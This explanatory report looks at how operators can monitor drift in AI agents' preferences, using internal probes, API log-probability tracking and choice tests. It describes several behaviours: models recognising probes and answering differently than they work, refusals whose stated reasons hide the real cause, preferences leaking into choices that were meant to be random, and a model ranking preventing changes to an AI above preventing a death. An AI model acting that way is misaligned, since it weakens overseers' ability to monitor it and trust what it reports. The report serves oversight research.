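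The meaning of a direction can even change during one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After they replayed a conversation about a model's consciousness, the direction still worked for general science questions. But it reversed for questions about the conversation's subject, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, so true answers now had the readings of false ones. An operator who tested the direction only on general questions would have missed the reversal.

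This makes internal readings harder to trust in agents with long contexts or large memories, which are also the agents whose preferences can drift without an update. Taking every reading in a short, fixed context avoids the problem but leaves out the notes and past actions that may have caused the drift.

### Tracking output probabilities

A cheaper method uses only the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some services return these as logarithms, called *log probabilities*. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Most changes to a model affect all its parameters, so even this meaningless prompt can reveal a change.

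The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the service processes each request alongside others. The team therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods:

S = average over tokens of |average log probability in period 1 − average in period 2|.

If three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.3 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2. To find out whether chance could explain this, the test repeatedly shuffles all the responses into two random groups and counts how often S is at least 0.2.

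The team tried the test on 290 modified versions of five small open models. A comparison with a modified model had a higher S than a comparison between two samples from an unmodified one about 92% of the time. The figure was 88% for a test that compared scores on algebra questions and 67% for one that compared longer replies. The new test could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it was less sensitive to a lighter form that changes the parameters much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the new test every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two tests.

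For more than four months, the team also monitored 189 commercial endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They compared each day only with the day before, so they could have missed gradual drift. Saving January's log probabilities as a fixed baseline would avoid this.

The test can't show what changed, because a software update and a new preference might produce the same S. It also can't detect drift that comes from the agent's instructions or memory if the operator sends "x" to the model without them.

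To learn about a preference, the operator can instead send the whole agent a choice probe and read the probabilities of the two answers, as Nutter and colleagues did with their models. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) defines a preference in this way, as how a model distributes probability among equally valid answers. The difference between the two log probabilities is the utility gap:

g = ln P(A) − ln P(B).

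For the coding agent, a few requests would be enough to show the fall from 9.2 to 6.9. This requires the agent to answer without reasoning first and the service to return the probability of the unlikely answer, but many services return probabilities for only the most probable tokens.

Outside auditors have limited access to all of these measures. Persona vectors, the assistant axis and utility probes require a model's activations, so auditors can use them only on open models or with the developer's cooperation. Log probabilities are easier to get, but they are not always available. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tested on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 returned them, for between 5 and 20 tokens each. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there but not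 on OpenAI's own service.

A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and return stored answers to it. Even if providers do not do this, auditors still depend on them to explain any apparent changes. When the team asked four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

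## Whether measured preferences predict what a system does

Choice tests are useful only if a system's answers are related to what it does when it works. The same is true of internal readings that researchers calibrate against those answers. Suppose the coding agent still chooses a full check with a 30-minute wait about half the time in every monthly test, but its log shows fewer and fewer full checks. The tests would show no drift even though the agent's behavior had changed. Or its answers might shift while it checked its edits exactly as before, and the operator might spend a week looking for the cause. A coherent ranking rules out neither case, because coherence only means that the answers agree with one another.

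### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The choices were about political policies and about saving animals and people of different religions and nationalities. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. Developers presumably never intended some of these preferences. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe.

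The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language-model judges compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. The team collected 8,400 of these comparisons and ran others in which the prompts differed in another way.

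| First prompt | Second prompt | First text wins (ties excluded) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea to try harder | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The plea to try harder clearly helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it. The preferred outcome didn't clearly help in any of the 28. Even the top of its interval, 53.6%, is a shift of 0.14 in log-odds, about an eighth of the plea's effect.

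Zhou and Ackerman also checked several other explanations. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference. The models had room to improve, because the plea had produced much better texts than the ordinary prompt, while the texts for preferred outcomes were no better than the ordinary ones. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't lead to better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

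The models wrote worse texts for harmful causes, which complicates this result because it shows that the promised outcome can affect quality. The team chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and removed outright refusals before the judging, so the worse texts may have been a milder form of refusal. It is also possible that preferences affect effort only when an outcome is extreme, and Zhou and Ackerman can't rule out an effect at higher utilities than they tested.

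The study concludes that a coherent ranking is not evidence that the preferences act as incentives or affect behaviour elsewhere. The experiment supports the point about incentives well, but it didn't test choices between actions. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will order tea, but won't necessarily write a better essay to win a cup of it. The coding agent chooses whether to run the full check rather than earning it as a prize for good work, so a choice test resembles its decision more closely than these writing tasks do. But skipping a check also saves effort, and this study gives a reason to doubt that a preference test can predict effort.

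### Advice, refusals and accuracy

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of five unnamed models with several kinds of behavior. The models chose between 72 potential donation recipients, covering all 2,556 pairs. They also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and these rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those from the pairwise choices. In separate conversations, the models gave users advice on donations or answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. In the reading task, the user claimed to be in a competition where correct answers would win money for one of the recipients.

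| Conduct | Rank correlation with measured preferences |
|---|---|
| Which of two entities to recommend | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| How to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to advise, more often for less-preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five |
| Accuracy on reading questions | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear link in two |
| Refusing reading questions, more often for less-preferred entities | 0.69 in one model, −0.54 in one, no clear link in one; two never refused |

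The close match with donation advice is partly unsurprising, because asking which entity a user should support is much like asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are better evidence that preferences affect behavior, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

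The reasons the models gave for refusing were not always reliable. When one model refused a reading question that would have benefited an entity it ranked low, it was more likely to object that answering would be cheating. An operator who read only the explanations could have missed the entity's role in the refusal.

The effects on accuracy were tiny. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

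Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools: 53 general assistant tasks and 16 security challenges. They found no significant difference between tasks that benefited a model's five favourite entities and those that benefited its five least favourite. However, each model had only about 1,300 runs per group for the assistant tasks and 400 for the security challenges. Chance alone could typically move the difference by up to 2 points on the assistant tasks and 3.5 on the security challenges, so an effect as small as the one in the reading task would have gone undetected.

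The measured preferences predicted the models' recommendations much better than they predicted the quality of the models' work. An operator could reasonably use a similar test to monitor an agent that recommends suppliers, but not to check whether the agent takes less care with orders from suppliers it ranks low.

### Choices that should have been random

Preferences can also affect a choice when the user asks the model to ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities, such as a hike or a hunting trip, from 0 to 100. In new conversations, they gave each model two of the activities and asked it to pick one completely at random for a group of friends. They collected 10,000 picks per model and compared the model's earlier rating of each activity with how often it picked that activity.

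For GPT-5.5, the correlation was 0.82. When the team gave the model a clock that returned the time to a millionth of a second, the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them, rather than fixing a rule in advance, such as picking the first activity if the last digit was even. The correlation was still 0.53. With a simulated coin, for which heads naturally means the first option, the correlation fell to about 0.14, within the range of chance. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured its preferred activities only when it had no tool.

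The ratings may partly reflect what the models thought would be good for the friends. When the team asked the models separately what would be good for the friends, the answers correlated strongly with the preference ratings. For most models, the preference ratings explained the picks better than these answers did, but the team could not rule out the other explanation.

These results suggest that measured preferences influence a decision most when the user's request and the available tools leave it open. The coding agent's choice between checks is such a decision, so a fixed rule about when to run the full suite might make the agent's preferences matter less, much as the coin did.

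Betley and colleagues also ran an exploratory test in which they told models to send money with a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Every model made more attempts for some recipients than for others, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks showed no such differences in effort. The results may differ because an agent facing an error has to choose repeatedly whether to try again, while a model writing an essay has no such explicit choice. But the differences between recipients don't establish that an earlier choice test would have predicted which recipients got more attempts.

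### Measurements that depend on the question

Even when a preference affects conduct, the test may measure it in the wrong setting. Trhlik and colleagues, who found that exchange rates varied between writing jobs, also asked models to compare 15 countries on questions ranging from which has better "vibes" to which is more democratic. In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the job produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rephrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's sampling. A monitor whose results hold when questions are rephrased can therefore still be wrong about another kind of work.

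Many preferences in the utility test changed between contexts despite the high overall correlation. Of the 50 outcomes, 60.8% changed rank significantly between at least two of the five contexts. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script context and for none in the other three contexts.

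One of those three contexts was the bare question, with no job attached. Answers to it differed from those in the other contexts more than average, although researchers often treat this form as neutral. All five models also favoured richer countries more when asked this way than they did on average. If the coding agent's work shifts from spelling fixes to payment code, its choices could change while its answers to a bare question stay the same.

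The form of the question matters too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for dollar amounts. One kind of question asked for the most that the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. Another showed two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find them equally attractive. If U is the most the person would pay for each item, the second answer should be

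[U(B) − price of B] − [U(A) − price of A].

Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $360, and up to $500 for flight B, which costs $520. The formula gives (500 − 520) − (400 − 360) = −60, so B would have to become $60 cheaper to be as good a choice as A. If the model instead estimates that B could cost $10 more and still be as good a choice as A, that estimate implies choosing B, while the first two imply choosing A.

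The team asked each question 15 times, or 4,500 calls per model, so that random variation would mostly average out. No single set of values explained all of any model's answers. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The two kinds of question clearly supported opposite choices in 2.1% to 12.5% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model.

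These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, and the team did not compare them with simple choices between two options. Even so, the result is another reason to ask the question in the same form every month. That should cancel a constant discrepancy, but the answers might still not match the waits that the agent accepts at work.

A model's choices can be consistent with one another and still depend on how the options are presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between investment portfolios rarely gave circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, but often treated identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions changed.

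### Recognising a probe

A choice question with two labelled options and a one-letter reply looks very different from a coding job with files, tools and a user waiting. An agent may behave differently in the two without intending to deceive. Its training may have taught it to give careful answers to questions about care but had less effect on what it does at the end of a long job. Slama and colleagues note that their models might have recognised the prompts as research, with unclear effects on the results.

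Suppose the agent's share of full checks at work falls from 88% to 73%. If it recognises 80% of the probes and answers those as it did in January, the share in the test falls only to 85%. Recognition can also make a stable agent appear to drift. Suppose the share at work stays at 73%, but the agent does full checks on 95% of the probes it recognises. If it recognises 10% of the probes in January and 50% in June, the share in the test rises from 75% to 84%, and the operator would think that the agent had become more careful.

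A measure also becomes less reliable when people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Training a system on the probes can cause this, and selecting a system by its score can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of the agent's instructions, all of which lead to the same conduct, and tests each with 400 probes on which the agent is almost equally likely to choose either option. Chance moves each result by about 2.5 percentage points, so the best of the ten will appear about four points better than it is. If some versions change the agent's answers to the probes without changing its work, the developer will tend to pick one of those.

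Tests can also stop working as models change. One older test of whether models explain their answers honestly plants a hint in the prompt. Betley and colleagues point out that this test is often less informative for recent models because they ignore the hint. The models may have improved in this respect, but a good result on the test now provides little evidence about other influences on their answers.

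### Making probes more informative

One response to these problems is to put the probes inside real tasks, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) provides some evidence for this approach. In the study, language models played three games in which a player's own gain can conflict with the interests of other players or the environment, and also took 15 standard tests of the same preferences. The preferences measured by the tests did not consistently predict what the language models did in the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game had some success in predicting choices in the others.

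Their method also allows for imperfect decisions, such as repeating an earlier action or giving little weight to later consequences. It calculates the value of an action as

value = immediate change in utility + δ · value of what follows,

averaged over the possible results, where δ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a full check costs the coding agent 10 minutes now and saves an average of 14 minutes of repairs later. With δ = 1 the check is worth 4 minutes, but with δ = 0.5 it is worth −3. The agent could begin to skip checks because it gives less weight to the future, although it values a minute as it did before. A probe that mentions only the immediate wait would not reveal this change, whereas a complete task that includes the repairs might.

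The agent might also skip checks because it has become more confident in its edits. Yamin, Tang and colleagues address this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its choice, then fitting the costs that best explain the decision. For the coding agent, the operator could ask how likely an edit is to contain a bug before offering it the choice of checks.

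Betley and colleagues used a design that an operator could adapt to test an agent's preferences during a task. They asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. The same model had written all the answers, but the team labelled them at random with the names of four different models. An unbiased agent would pick each name 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. The agents' messages to the user never mentioned the labels. An operator could repeat this test monthly with new files, and because the labels are random, differences in answer quality would not explain the result. An agent might still recognise the task as a test, but it looks much more like ordinary work than a choice between A and B does.

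Another reply is to use only probes that have been shown to predict the conduct of concern. Slama and colleagues' results support this, since the same preferences predicted donation advice well and accuracy poorly. However, the study compared different entities at one time. To monitor drift, an operator needs to know whether conduct changes when answers to a probe change. The operator could run 20 versions of the coding agent with different instructions and memories, give them the same set of edits, and compare their answers to the probes with the share of edits each version checks fully. Twenty versions would give only a rough estimate. If the measured correlation were 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The operator would also have to repeat the comparison after a major update, because the relationship between answers and work might be different in the new model.

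The most cautious response is to treat a shift in the probes as a reason to investigate. This is sensible given how unevenly preferences predict conduct, but these studies didn't test whether it helps operators find problems sooner. Its value depends on how often the probes shift when conduct changes. Suppose the agent's conduct changes in 10% of months, and the probes shift in 60% of those months and in 10% of the others. A shift means a 40% chance that conduct has changed, which justifies checking the log and replaying some old work, but not replacing the model straight away. If the probes don't shift, there is still about a 5% chance that conduct has changed, so the operator has to keep checking the log in those months too.
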